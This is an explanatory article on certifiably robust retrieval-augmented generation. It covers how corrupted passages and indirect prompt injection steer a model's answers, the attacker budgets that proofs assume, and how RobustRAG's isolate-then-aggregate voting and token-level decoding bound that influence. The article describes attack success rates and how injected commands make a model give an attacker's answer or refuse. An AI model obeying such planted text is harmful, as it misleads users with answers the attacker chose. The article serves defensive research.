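# Certifiably robust retrieval-augmented generation: provable guarantees when some retrieved passages are corrupted

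## What a guarantee against corrupted passages says

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up texts relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model along with the question. Developers use RAG because the knowledge a model retains from training is incomplete and goes out of date. Bing Chat, Perplexity, ChatGPT's search function and the AI Overviews in Google's results all use it. However, many of the texts come from strangers, and anyone whose text turns up in the search can try to steer the answer. Researchers in certifiably robust RAG design systems for which they can prove a limit on this interference. The proof, called a certificate, covers every attack of a stated size, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

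### Two steps and one bad passage

A RAG system works in two steps. In the first, retrieval, a component called the retriever compares the question with the texts in a knowledge base and returns the k best matches in ranked order. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual mechanism: the retriever turns the question and every text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents meaning, and ranks the texts by how similar their vectors are to the question's. A web search engine can do the same job. Each retrieved text is a passage. In the second step, generation, the system strings an instruction i, the question q and the passages p₁ to pₖ together into one prompt, and the model writes its response r:

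r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

The sign ⊕ stands for putting one text after another. This undefended arrangement is ordinary RAG.

Suppose a user asks for the name of the highest mountain, and the system retrieves ten passages. Nine are honest, and several of them mention Everest. The tenth is a long, authoritative-sounding text claiming that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. All ten go into the same prompt with nothing to mark the false one, and the model may well answer "Mount Fuji". Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, with ten passages per question. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly. They then replaced one passage in ten with a false text in the style of PoisonedRAG,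 a published attack, and repeated the falsehood ten times within the passage. Accuracy fell to 16%, and 80% of the responses contained the attacker's chosen answer. The same model scored 8% without retrieval, so a single corrupted passage removed nearly all the accuracy that retrieval had added.

Instead of false information, an attacker's passage can contain a command to give a particular answer when someone asks a particular question. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved material as one stream of text. In the same experiment, it cut accuracy to 5%. Zhang and colleagues compared thirteen attacks and found a similar ordering on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries. The simplest injected commands produced the attacker's answer 94% of the time, compared with 62% for the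 simplest false passages. Some attackers only try to make the system reply "I don't know", either to one question or to every question that contains a trigger word.

A guarantee proved for every possible text covers both false content and injected instructions. Other proofs rely on some property of false claims, so they may not cover injected instructions. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state in *PRA-RAG* that their defence is aimed mainly at poisoned texts rather than prompt injection. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) require the corrupted passages to lead to answers that contradict those from honest passages. They argue that injected commands will do this too, because an attacker who leaves the answer unchanged gains nothing. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to promote a product, but less obviously right for one who wants the model to refuse, since a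 refusal need not contradict any answer.

### What the attacker may do

Xiang and colleagues presented their defence, RobustRAG, as the first with a certificate against corrupted passages. They assume an attacker who knows the defence and its settings, the model and its weights, the contents of the knowledge base and the question. The attacker may write anything and place it at any rank in the retrieved list. The only restriction is that the attacker controls at most k' of the k retrieved passages, where k' is the corruption budget. The budget counts only retrieved passages, so an attacker who publishes ten thousand web pages stays within a budget of one if only one of them is retrieved for the question.

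Published attacks rely on much less knowledge and access than certificates allow for. By Zhang and colleagues' count, none of the thirteen attacks uses the model's internal parameters, one requires knowledge of what is in the knowledge base, six require access to the retriever, and ten require knowing the target question in advance. Certificates deliberately assume a better-informed attacker so that the bound also holds against every weaker one and remains valid if the source code leaks.

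Nobody proves the budget, k', which is the assumed maximum number of corrupted passages. Xiang and colleagues defend a small k' by pointing to web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over all the top-ranked sites. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, a preprint about software agents that store memories of past conversations, objects that RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both treat the number of corrupted passages as known beforehand. Sharma argues that in a store to which users keep adding entries, this number depends on how persistent the attacker is. If more than k' of the retrieved passages are corrupted, the certificate no longer applies.

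A budget of one can also mean two things. Under injection, the attacker inserts k' new passages, which push the k' lowest-ranked honest ones off the list. With k = 10 and k' = 1, the tenth passage disappears and the first nine stay in their original order. The loss is usually small, because lower-ranked passages tend to add little. Under modification, the attacker can replace any k' passages, and a sensible attacker would start with the most useful. Certification must then consider all ten ways of losing one passage, or all 120 ways of losing three, and keep the worst result. Injection is the special case of modification in which the bottom k' passages are replaced, so a certificate against modification also covers injection, but the reverse does not follow. Shen and colleagues use the word "inject", but their formal attacker picks any k' positions and replaces the passages there, which is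 modification as defined here.

### The lowest score over all permitted attacks

To turn this into a number we need a way of scoring answers. Let a be a reference answer that somebody has written down beforehand, and let M(r, a) be a score that is never negative and rises with the quality of the response r. For short questions Xiang and colleagues set M to 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and to 0 otherwise. For longer texts they have a second language model award up to 100 points. Write Pₖ for the honest list of passages, and A(Pₖ, k') for the set of all lists that an attacker with budget k' can make out of it. A defence has τ-robustness on a question if

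M(r', a) ≥ τ for every response r' that the defended system gives to a list in A(Pₖ, k').

The largest τ for which a system is τ-robust is the lowest score that any permitted attack can cause. Every system is τ-robust with τ = 0, so a guarantee is useful only if τ is above 0. When the score can only be 0 or 1, the proof either succeeds or fails for each question.

Certified accuracy is the average of τ over a set of test questions, which is the share of questions certain to be answered correctly under every attack within the budget. For injection, on the 100 RealtimeQA questions with ten passages of which one is corrupt, the best version of RobustRAG on Mistral-7B reached a certified accuracy of 38%. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy with no corrupted passage, was 71%. Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the calculation for modification, the 38%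 fell to 28%, and on Natural Questions one variant fell from 29% to 13%, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret unless the type of attack is stated.

Any flaw in the score also carries over to the guarantee. If M only checks that the reference answer appears somewhere, a response that mentions both Everest and Fuji counts as correct, and the certificate covers it. Xiang and colleagues note that their procedure works with any scoring function, so a stricter one could replace theirs, though the percentages would then change.

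### Why attacking the system is not enough

Testing a system with one particular attack can overestimate τ but never underestimate it. The test measures attacked accuracy, the accuracy under that attack, while τ is the minimum accuracy over all permitted attacks. The size of the overestimate depends on the skill of whoever designed the attack, and attacks have often been too weak. In the study of adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to fool a classifier), researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had survived attacks by their own developers.

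RobustRAG shows how far certified accuracy can fall below accuracy under actual attacks. Under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried on RealtimeQA, the version with 38% certified accuracy answered 72% of the questions correctly, one question more than with no attack. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack is unknown, but it lies between 38%, which the proof guarantees, and the clean accuracy of 71%. It cannot exceed the clean accuracy because an attacker could insert a harmless copy of the passage that drops off the list. The 33 questions between those two figures may include some that a cleverer attacker could make the system get wrong and others that are safe but for which the proof fails.

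Proving such a guarantee is difficult because the attacker can write any text, so the set A(Pₖ, k') is infinite and no one can run the model on all of it. Ordinary RAG offers no way around this, because a corrupted passage shares a prompt with the uncorrupted ones and can affect every word of the output, and no one has a theory of large language models good enough to rule anything out. The designers of certified systems therefore change the system so that corrupted text can affect the output only in a limited way, with a known bound. For example, if the model answers a multiple-choice question once for each passage and the system counts the answers, a corrupted passage can contribute only one vote, whatever it contains. The infinitely many attacks then reduce to a few cases, with only a few possible outputs.

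Once there is a finite set R that contains every response an attacker could produce, τ is found by scoring each member of R against the reference answer and taking the lowest score. If R also includes responses that no real attack could produce, τ may be below the true minimum, which makes the certificate pessimistic but still valid. R must not omit any response that an attack could produce, because that response might score below τ. Xiang and colleagues also have the model choose the most probable word at each step instead of drawing at random, so that the same passages always yield the same response and the word "every" in the definition has a clear meaning.

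### The algorithm that runs and the algorithm that certifies

A certified defence consists of two procedures that are often confused. Operators deploy the inference algorithm, which takes the question and whatever passages the retriever has returned, corrupted or not, and produces an answer. Researchers use the certification algorithm to evaluate the defence. It starts from passages they assume are uncorrupted, works out every response that an attacker could cause by corrupting k' of them, and scores these responses against the reference answer.

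The second procedure requires knowing which of the ten retrieved passages are honest and what the reference answer is, and the operator of a live system knows neither. Certification can also be slow. In one version of RobustRAG, the model answers from each passage separately, and then writes its final answer from the keywords that enough of those answers share. To certify this version, the researchers must run the model on every combination of the keywords that an attacker could add or keep out, and when there are more than fifteen such keywords, they give up and record τ = 0. This is one way a question that may be safe ends up without a certificate.

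A certified accuracy of 38% therefore describes a test set and does not guarantee any particular live answer. It means that for 38 of these 100 questions, no single passage injected into these search results could have made this model answer incorrectly. An operator whose users ask similar questions and whose retriever returns similar passages might expect a similar proportion, although with only 100 questions the sampling error alone is nearly ten percentage points in either direction. The operator still would not know whether a given live question is one of the protected ones, and the user would see the same kind of answer either way.

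### When no defence can succeed

No method could have recovered all of the missing 62%. Xiang and colleagues sort passages into useful honest ones, honest ones without relevant information, and malicious ones. They argue that if the passages are the only evidence, even a human reader couldn't answer reliably unless the useful honest ones outnumbered the malicious ones.

Suppose that two passages support Everest, two support Fuji, and six are about something else. An attacker who wrote the Fuji pair could have matched the Everest pair in style, detail and tone. The same ten texts could also appear in a world where Fuji really is the highest mountain and an attacker wrote the Everest pair. Any method that works from the texts alone must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. For a given k', whether a guarantee is possible therefore depends on the number of useful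 passages, not on k. If only one of ten passages is useful, no defence can guarantee the right answer at k' = 1, even though nine of the ten are honest. The number of useful passages varies by question, so a fixed k' rules out a guarantee for some questions and leaves a comfortable margin for others. In the experiments on RealtimeQA, certified accuracy fell to zero once half of the ten passages were corrupt.

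Other authors state the limit in terms of the whole list. Shen and colleagues assume that k' is much smaller than k and say that an accurate and robust defence is otherwise fundamentally impossible. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned passages from a model's internal signals, describes robustness against a corrupted majority as information-theoretically impossible without external ground truth.

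That last condition leaves room for external evidence, which could come from the model's own memory or from the search ranking. Memory is little help on recent news for a model that scores 8% there without retrieval, though the same model scores 30% on Natural Questions, which are older. Xiang and colleagues decline to rely on rank or date because attackers can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues build their defence around rank because search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages away from the top. Each position seems right for the retriever its proponents have in mind, since a major search engine has benefited from that work and a company's internal document index usually has not.

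### Four things that "provable" can mean

The guarantee discussed so far is that the answer is correct. Authors also use "provable" and "certified" for three other results, none of which is equivalent to guaranteeing a correct answer.

The first alternative is to guarantee that the answer does not change. It comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a few categories. *Text-CRS* (2023), a paper on certified text classification, sets out the standard form, in which the classifier provably returns the same label as before if an attacker alters the input by no more than a certain amount, called the certified radius. This kind of proof requires no reference answer, so it can cover wrong answers as well as correct ones. A system that wrongly answers "K2" without an attack, and would still do so under every attack, fully satisfies this guarantee. In the voting example,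 Xiang and colleagues first show that the winner of the vote cannot change, then compare it with the reference answer to reach their own guarantee.

Sharma proves a slightly different guarantee, an upper limit on the probability that the response is the false claim the attacker wanted. He classifies responses as correct, malicious or neither, so a system could satisfy the limit with a useless reply.

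A clean-selection guarantee gives conditions under which none of the retrieved passages that the defence selects for the final step is corrupted. Shen and colleagues call their method λ-robust if this happens with probability λ. They show that λ approaches 1 as k grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt and that the model which checks answers for contradictions makes few enough errors. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, prove exact recovery of a set of honest passages about half the size of the original list. They assume that honest passages are in the majority and that corrupted ones are measurably separated from them in the internal representation of a separate language model. They acknowledge that some false passages may not meet the second condition, and they expect the method to work only on those that do. Even when the conditions hold, the model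 may answer incorrectly from the selected passages, and the selection may have left out the only honest passage containing the answer. Shen and colleagues also observe that a corrupted passage in the selection does not always change the answer.

The fourth guarantee limits how far a representation can shift. Tan and colleagues combine the embeddings of the retrieved passages into one vector and prove that corrupting a limited number of passages can turn this vector by no more than a certain angle. The theorem does not involve the model's response or a reference answer. It also does not establish how far the vector can turn before the response changes, so it does not bound changes in the answer. Sentences about Everest and Fuji that differ in a single word can have embeddings that lie close together, so even a small turn may change the answer.

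### Bounds that assume no attacker

All four guarantees are claims about an adversary. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) also certifies RAG systems, but against ordinary error. It measures the system's error on a calibration set, a sample of questions with reference texts, for example as one minus a score for overlap with the reference. From this it computes an upper bound on the system's risk that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. More calibration samples make the bound tighter.

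The argument depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. In the basic version, both must come from the same distribution, and a further theorem allows the distribution to shift by a bounded amount. Neither condition holds when an attacker writes a passage for one particular question after calibration and chooses the most damaging wording. However, this kind of bound also covers hallucinations and poor retrieval, which a certificate against corruption doesn't account for unless they spoil an answer in the test set.

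Kang and colleagues also prove that, with a retriever and a model of reasonable quality, RAG has a lower risk bound than the same model without retrieval. But one hostile passage can make RAG perform worse than the model alone. In the RealtimeQA experiment, ordinary RAG with a single injected command scored 5%, while the model without retrieval scored 8%.

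## Majority voting over isolated passages

Ordinary RAG fails because a corrupted passage is in the same prompt as the clean ones. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024 and later revised, keeps the passages apart. With ten retrieved passages, the system runs the model ten times, each time on the question and a single passage, then combines the ten answers into one. Xiang and colleagues call this isolate-then-aggregate. The attacker can therefore change only the answers that come from corrupted passages, whatever those passages contain.

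Isolating passages doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the final answer, because a bad rule for combining the answers could let one override all the others. The combining rule is easiest to analyse for multiple-choice questions, where it is a majority vote. Each passage yields one vote, and the system returns the option with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half.

The prompt lists four candidate answers, A to D, and a fifth option, E, "No information found". Many retrieved passages do not contain the answer, and the model can choose E for these. The examples below treat E as an abstention, because if it counted as a vote, it would tend to win whenever most of the passages were irrelevant.

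### How large the lead must be

Suppose the question is again which mountain is the highest, and the options are Everest, K2, Fuji and Denali. Ten honest passages, in the retriever's order, produce these isolated answers:

Everest, Everest, K2, Everest, abstention, Everest, K2, Everest, abstention, Everest

Everest wins by six votes to two. An attacker then injects one passage, which pushes the tenth passage off the list. This removes one vote for Everest, so the nine surviving passages split five to two. Whatever it contains, the injected passage can add only one vote, to any option. If that vote goes to K2, Everest still wins five to three.

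The general argument is equally short. Let A be the number of votes for the leading option among the k − k' surviving honest passages, and B the number for the runner-up. The injected passages cannot remove any of the A votes, and they can add at most k' votes to B. The leader therefore wins under every attack if

A − B > k'.

An option in third place has fewer votes than the runner-up, so it cannot win either. When the inequality holds, the set R of possible responses contains only the leading option. For τ-robustness, τ is then 1 if this option matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. When the inequality fails, the certification algorithm records τ = 0.

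Under modification, the most damaging choice is to replace passages that vote for the leader. Each replacement takes one vote from the leader and can give one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. With A and B now counted over all k honest passages, the condition in the first version of the paper by Xiang and colleagues is A − k' > B + k', or

A − B > 2k'.

For the ten votes above, the worst results (Everest first, K2 second) are as follows.

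| Corruption budget k' | Honest votes left after injection | Worst result under injection | Worst result under modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–2 | 5–3 | 5–3 |
| 2 | 5–2 | 5–4 | 4–4 |
| 3 | 4–2 | 4–5 | 3–5 |

With a budget of two, the answer is certified against injection but not against modification, where the attacker can force a tie. Both inequalities are strict, so a certificate based on them is valid under any tie-breaking rule, even one that always favours the attacker. A system that broke ties in favour of the option listed first would still answer Everest at four votes each, and a certificate that accounted for this rule could cover that case.

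For a given k', certification depends only on the lead, however many passages abstain. If two of the nine surviving passages vote for Everest and seven abstain, the lead is two and the answer is certified for k' = 1. If five vote for Everest and four for K2, more passages vote but the lead is only one, so the certificate fails. It also fails if one passage votes for Everest and eight abstain, consistent with the limit on every defence. If every useful passage votes correctly and all the others abstain, the lead is the number of surviving useful passages, and voting certifies every question on which they outnumber the corrupted ones. Voting falls short of the limit when honest passages produce wrong votes or useful ones produce abstentions.

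Under majority voting, an attacker who only wants the system to refuse gains little from injecting passages. A passage that makes the model abstain adds no vote to any option, and the votes from the uncorrupted passages still count.

The bound is also nearly exact. If the lead is smaller than k', an attacker can change the answer by writing k' passages from which the model picks the runner-up, and passages written to do this usually succeed. A failed certificate therefore nearly always indicates a real weakness.

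### What an operator can infer from the votes

These calculations require a list known to be uncorrupted, which an operator does not have. The operator can still see the vote counts, which support a weaker conclusion.

Let A and B be the vote counts for the top two answers in the operator's retrieved list, and assume that at most k' of its passages are corrupt. The clean list, which the retriever would have returned without an attack, differs from this one in at most k' passages. Restoring it could take up to k' votes from the winner and add up to k' to the runner-up, so if A − B > 2k', the clean list would have produced the same answer. The threshold is 2k' even when the attacker can only inject passages, because the corrupt passages may all have voted for the winner and the operator does not know how the clean passages they displaced would have voted.

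For example, an operator who sees seven votes for Everest, one for K2 and two abstentions has a lead of six. This is enough to show that two corrupted passages did not change the answer, but not enough for three. A lead greater than k' but no greater than 2k' shows only that the honest passages still on the list would have chosen the same winner by themselves.

A certified answer can still be wrong. If seven honest news sites have copied the same mistaken report, the vote can be seven to nothing for a wrong answer, and the large margin proves only that an attacker was not responsible. A narrow margin does not show that an attack occurred, since honest sources often disagree. The value of k' is also an assumption that the operator must supply.

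The argument requires the model to give the same answer every time it reads a given honest passage in isolation. It will do so if it chooses the most probable word at each step and the prompt for each passage does not depend on the others. With one passage per prompt, rearranging the list does not help the attacker either, because the order of the votes does not affect the result.

### Reading passages in groups

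Some questions need more than one passage. One web page may give Everest's height and another K2's, and neither on its own says which is higher. Xiang and colleagues restrict their tests to questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts. But RobustRAG also has a setting for reading several passages together. The system puts ω adjacent passages into each prompt, where ω is the group size, and each group yields one vote. The number of groups is

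m = ⌈k/ω⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Larger groups generally improve clean accuracy, because the model has more material for each answer. They also leave fewer votes, and one corrupted passage can now spoil the honest ones that share its group.

With k = 10, groups of two give five votes, groups of three give four (the last group has one passage), and groups of five give two. In the worst case, the k' corrupted passages each land in a different group and corrupt k' of the m votes. A certificate is possible only if the unaffected groups outnumber the corrupted ones, which requires m > 2k'. Tolerating one corrupted passage requires at least three groups, so the group size ω can be at most 4. Tolerating three requires at least seven groups, which leaves only ω = 1. If ω = k, the system is ordinary RAG, with a single vote that one corrupted passage spoils.

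Grouping also complicates the proof. Each group consists of neighbours in the ranked list, so an injected passage moves every passage below it down one place and changes which uncorrupted passages are grouped together. It can therefore change the votes of groups that don't contain it. Xiang and colleagues handle this by checking every position at which the injected passages could appear, and they illustrate the procedure with k = 6, ω = 2 and k' = 1.

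Without an attack, the groups are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). An injected passage, written c, displaces passage 6 and can take any of the six positions.

| Position of c | Resulting groups | Honest groups that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (c, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) | (2, 3) and (4, 5) |
| 2 | (1, c), (2, 3), (4, 5) | (2, 3) and (4, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 2), (c, 3), (4, 5) | (1, 2) and (4, 5) |
| 4 | (1, 2), (3, c), (4, 5) | (1, 2) and (4, 5) |
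| 5 | (1, 2), (3, 4), (c, 5) | (1, 2) and (3, 4) |
| 6 | (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, c) | (1, 2) and (3, 4) |

The six positions reduce to three cases. Each case has two honest groups and one corrupted group, so both honest groups must vote for the same option to give it a lead of two. The certification algorithm computes τ for each case and keeps the lowest value. A certificate therefore requires the model to answer correctly from (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5), two of which occur only when the list is attacked.

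Skipping this check could produce a false certificate. Suppose that passages 1, 2, 3 and 6 support Everest, passage 4 mistakenly supports K2, and passage 5 is irrelevant. The clean groups may vote three to zero for Everest, since passage 3 can outweigh the mistake in passage 4. Removing one of these groups would still leave Everest ahead by two, so the answer would appear safe. But if an attacker inserts a passage at the top, passages 4 and 5 form a group in which nothing contradicts passage 4. That group and the corrupted group both vote for K2, and Everest loses by two votes to one.

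For modification, the algorithm removes each possible set of k' passages and then inserts k' corrupted ones at each possible set of positions. In the example with six passages, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, which reduce to twelve distinct pairs of honest groups. With ten passages and k' = 3, injection has 120 possible sets of positions and modification has 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations before duplicates are removed, but checking them does not slow down the deployed system.

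### Earlier defences for training data and images

Majority voting had already been used to protect classifiers against corrupted training data. An attacker who can add examples to a classifier's training set may be able to change how it labels a particular image. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one training example alters only one part, so it can change only one vote.

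Their theorem gives the number of additions and removals that a prediction can withstand. Let c be the winning class, n_c its number of votes, and c' any other class. The number is

⌊(n_c − max over c' of (n_c' + 1[c' < c])) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The term 1[c' < c] is 1 if the rival class comes earlier in a fixed order and 0 otherwise. It is there because Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the earlier class. The division by two has the same reason as the 2k' in the modification condition: a changed vote can leave the winner and go to a rival. With a count of six votes to two, the formula gives 2 if the winner comes first in the order and 1 if the rival does. The theorem guarantees only that the prediction stays the same.

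On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, it certified at least half against nine.

Levine and Feizi avoid the shifting problem by assigning each training example to a part with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's own content. Adding or reordering other examples therefore doesn't change which part an example belongs to. RobustRAG could in principle assign passages the same way, but hashing works best with many items. If ten passages were assigned at random to five groups, at least one group would be empty about half the time, with no evidence to vote on.

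*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both the original method and this one come within a constant factor of the greatest robustness possible, if its conjecture about that maximum is true and the individual classifiers learn as much as possible from little data. That result concerns training sets and does not automatically apply to retrieved passages.

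A second forerunner protects image classifiers against adversarial patches, small areas such as stickers in which an attacker can set every pixel. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), whose first author later co-led the work on RobustRAG, gives two reasons why small patches are so effective. First, a standard network computes many local features, each from its own region of the image, and these regions can be large. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, they are 483 pixels wide and high, so a patch falls within most of them. Second, the network averages the features, so a few extreme values can decide the result. In the paper's experiment on ImageNet photographs, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made the network wrong 99.9% of the time.

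PatchGuard computes each feature from a much smaller region of the image, so a patch can affect only a few features. It then detects and masks features with suspiciously large values before combining the rest. Reading passages separately corresponds to using small regions. Voting limits the influence of each passage, as masking does for features, because each isolated answer counts for at most one vote, however forcefully the passage is worded.

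### The tests and the certified results

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on four datasets: RealtimeQA news questions with answer options, the same questions without options, Natural Questions, and a set of requests for short biographies. Certification can take a lot of computation, so they used 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and 50 biographies. Google Search supplied the passages. For the questions, each passage was the title and snippet of a search result, usually a sentence or two. For the biographies, each passage was the text of a web page, compressed by GPT-3.5.

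By default, the system used the top ten passages, read each one separately and allowed for one corrupted passage. The researchers assumed that everything Google returned was uncorrupted, though possibly irrelevant, and kept only questions with at least twenty valid passages. This filter probably favours well-covered topics, on which many passages agree and voting works well.

The three models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 and far behind the models of 2026. The proof holds for any model, but the percentages depend on how often a model picks the right option from one snippet and how often it abstains when the snippet is irrelevant. Newer models may do both better, but these tests don't measure how much better.

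On the multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy under injection of one passage was 71% for Mistral, 69.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Llama. With only 100 questions, these differences are too small to be meaningful. Mistral's clean accuracy with voting was 81%, so most of the questions it answered correctly were also certified. Its accuracy without retrieval was 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The prompt for that test told the model to choose E unless it had clear evidence, and Mistral evidently chose E often.

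GPT-3.5's 69.6% is better read as an estimate, unlike the other two figures. The researchers couldn't get the model to give the same output every time, so they averaged five runs. The vote-margin proof requires repeatable answers from the isolated passages, so it doesn't strictly apply here.

The first version of the paper gives Mistral's certified accuracy for larger budgets as well.

| Corruption budget k' | Injection | Modification |
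|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 53% | 41% |

The revised version also reports more than 50% under injection of three passages. A question needs a lead of at least four votes among the top seven passages to be certified against three injected passages. It needs a lead of at least seven among all ten to be certified against three modified passages, so on 41 of the 100 questions at least seven separate snippets must have led the model to the right option. At k' = 5, even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify a question against three injected or three modified passages.

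Xiang and colleagues revised the figure for modifying one passage from 67% to 59%, while the injection figure stayed at 71%. The revised paper describes a different procedure, which removes passages and then injects corrupted ones. With one passage per group, however, this leads to the same condition, A − B > 2k', so the new procedure does not explain the difference, and Xiang and colleagues do not comment on it. The later figure of 59% is safer to use.

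Much of this success depends on the answer options, which ensure that passages supporting the same answer produce the same vote. Without them, one passage might yield "Mount Everest" and another "The highest mountain is named Everest", and a simple count would give these one vote each, as different answers.

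## Combining predictions token by token for long answers

Voting on whole answers does not work for a biography, because ten passages read separately will produce ten different texts. One version of RobustRAG, keyword counting, has the model write a new text from the keywords that enough of these answers share. Xiang and colleagues also designed a method called secure decoding aggregation. It writes a single text, using all the passages together to choose each word.

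### How the system picks each token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. These next-token probabilities add up to 1. In greedy decoding, the model adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the calculation until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

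Secure decoding uses one prompt per passage, but all the prompts share the same text so far, written r̂. Each step goes as follows.

1. For each passage pⱼ, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given i ⊕ q ⊕ pⱼ ⊕ r̂.
2. The system adds up these probabilities across the passages, which gives each token a total.
3. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than the decoding threshold η, the system writes the top token.
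4. Otherwise it writes the no-retrieval token, which is the token the model would choose from the question and r̂ without any passage.

The system then adds the chosen token to every prompt and moves on to the next step.

Predicting each token from the same text so far removes much of the difficulty with wording. One passage may lead the model to favor starting with "Mount Everest" and another with "The highest mountain", but once the system has written "Mount", the model must continue from there whichever passage it is reading. Adding probabilities also loses less information than counting votes, because a passage that leaves the model undecided between "Mount" and "Everest" adds to both totals.

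Irrelevant passages would lead the model to reply "I don't know", which would add to the total for the token "I". Before writing the answer, the system therefore drops every passage for which the model would give that reply with a probability of at least 0.99.

Long texts are harder to certify than single votes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that changing one token alters the probabilities of all later ones. A proof that the tenth token is safe therefore no longer holds if an attacker can change the ninth. RobustRAG's certification algorithm handles this by finding which tokens an attacker could cause at each step, then repeating the analysis for every text that could result.

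### What an attacker can do to one token

Certification starts from the k − k' honest passages that survive an injection. Given the text so far, let A and B be the largest and second-largest token totals over these passages. The honest lead is A − B. A corrupted passage can contain anything, but the model still turns it into token probabilities between 0 and 1. The k' corrupted passages can therefore add between 0 and k' to any token's total, which raises or lowers the lead by at most k'.

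There are four cases.

| Honest lead A − B | What the system can write next |
|---|---|
| More than η + k' | The top token only |
| More than the gap between η and k', and at most η + k' | The top token or the no-retrieval token |
| More than 0, and at most η − k' | The no-retrieval token only |
| Anything else | No guarantee |

The proof that the top token is certain when the lead exceeds η + k' takes one line. Let x be the amount that the corrupted passages add to the top token, and y the amount that they add to any rival. The rival's honest total is at most B, and both x and y lie between 0 and k', so the new lead is at least

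(A + x) − (B + y) = (A − B) + (x − y) ≥ (A − B) − k' > η.

The top token is still ahead of every rival by more than η, so the system writes it.

If the top token's lead is somewhat smaller, the attacker can choose whether the system writes the top token or the no-retrieval token. The corrupted passages can support the top token to keep its lead above η, or support a rival to reduce that lead to η or less, in which case the system writes the no-retrieval token. They cannot put a rival ahead by more than η, because that would require k' − (A − B) > η, and the lead A − B is too large for this.

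If η is larger than k', the no-retrieval token is certain to be chosen when the top token's lead among the uncorrupted passages, A − B, is at most η − k'. Even if all the corrupted passages support the top token, its lead is at most (A − B) + k', which is no more than η. If they support a rival instead, any lead it gains is less than k', which is also below η.

In the remaining case, the top token's lead is so small that the attacker may be able to push another token ahead of it by more than η. The certification algorithm then stops and records τ = 0 for the whole question.

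### Three steps and the texts they allow

Suppose the question is where Everest is, with k' = 1 and η = 2. The top token is certain if its lead exceeds 3, and the no-retrieval token is certain if the lead is at most 1. If the lead is above 1 but no more than 3, either token can appear. For simplicity, each word is one token, and the opening words "Everest is in" are already certain. The honest passages produce these invented totals.

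| Text so far | Top token | Runner-up | Lead | No-retrieval token | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everest is in | Nepal (5.9) | the (1.2) | 4.7 | the | Nepal |
| Everest is in Nepal | and (4.4) | comma (2.1) | 2.3 | end marker | and, end marker |
| Everest is in Nepal and | Tibet (3.9) | China (3.4) | 0.5 | China | China |

The possible texts form a tree. From "Everest is in", a single branch leads to "Nepal", where the tree forks. One branch ends there, and the other continues to "and" and then "China", where we suppose the text reaches its length limit. The set R therefore contains two answers, "Everest is in Nepal" and "Everest is in Nepal and China". If the score only checks for the word "Nepal", both answers pass and τ is 1. If a judge gives the longer answer 90 points and the shorter one 70, τ is 70.

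Here the attacker can only cut the answer short. An injected passage about Mount Fuji cannot put "Fuji" into the text, because that would take a lead of more than 2. No uncorrupted passage supports the word, and the corrupted passage can add at most 1 to the word's total.

With η = 0, the same totals give no certificate. The lead at the third step is only 0.5, and one corrupted passage that makes the model give "China" a probability of 1 would raise its total to 4.4, ahead of "Tibet" on 3.9. This change is harmless, and the attacker could not have made the system write "India", because only a token with an honest total above 2.9 could overtake "Tibet". An algorithm that followed the extra branch might find nothing wrong, but RobustRAG's algorithm stops at this point.

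Allowing the text to vary helps because it is hard to prove that a long text will not change at all. Ghitu and Wicker attempt such proofs for poisoned training data. They divided human preference data among 20 models, which voted on every token. A certificate based on Deep Partition Aggregation covered only about the first six tokens on average against one altered training example, and half a token or less against nine. Ghitu and Wicker observe that many changes of wording do no harm, so they also certify a weaker property, that an attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful phrase. RobustRAG instead scores every text in the tree and keeps the lowest score.

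### How the threshold shifts the answer towards memory

The threshold η determines what the system does when the passages provide no clear winner. For a budget of one, the four cases cover these ranges of the honest lead.

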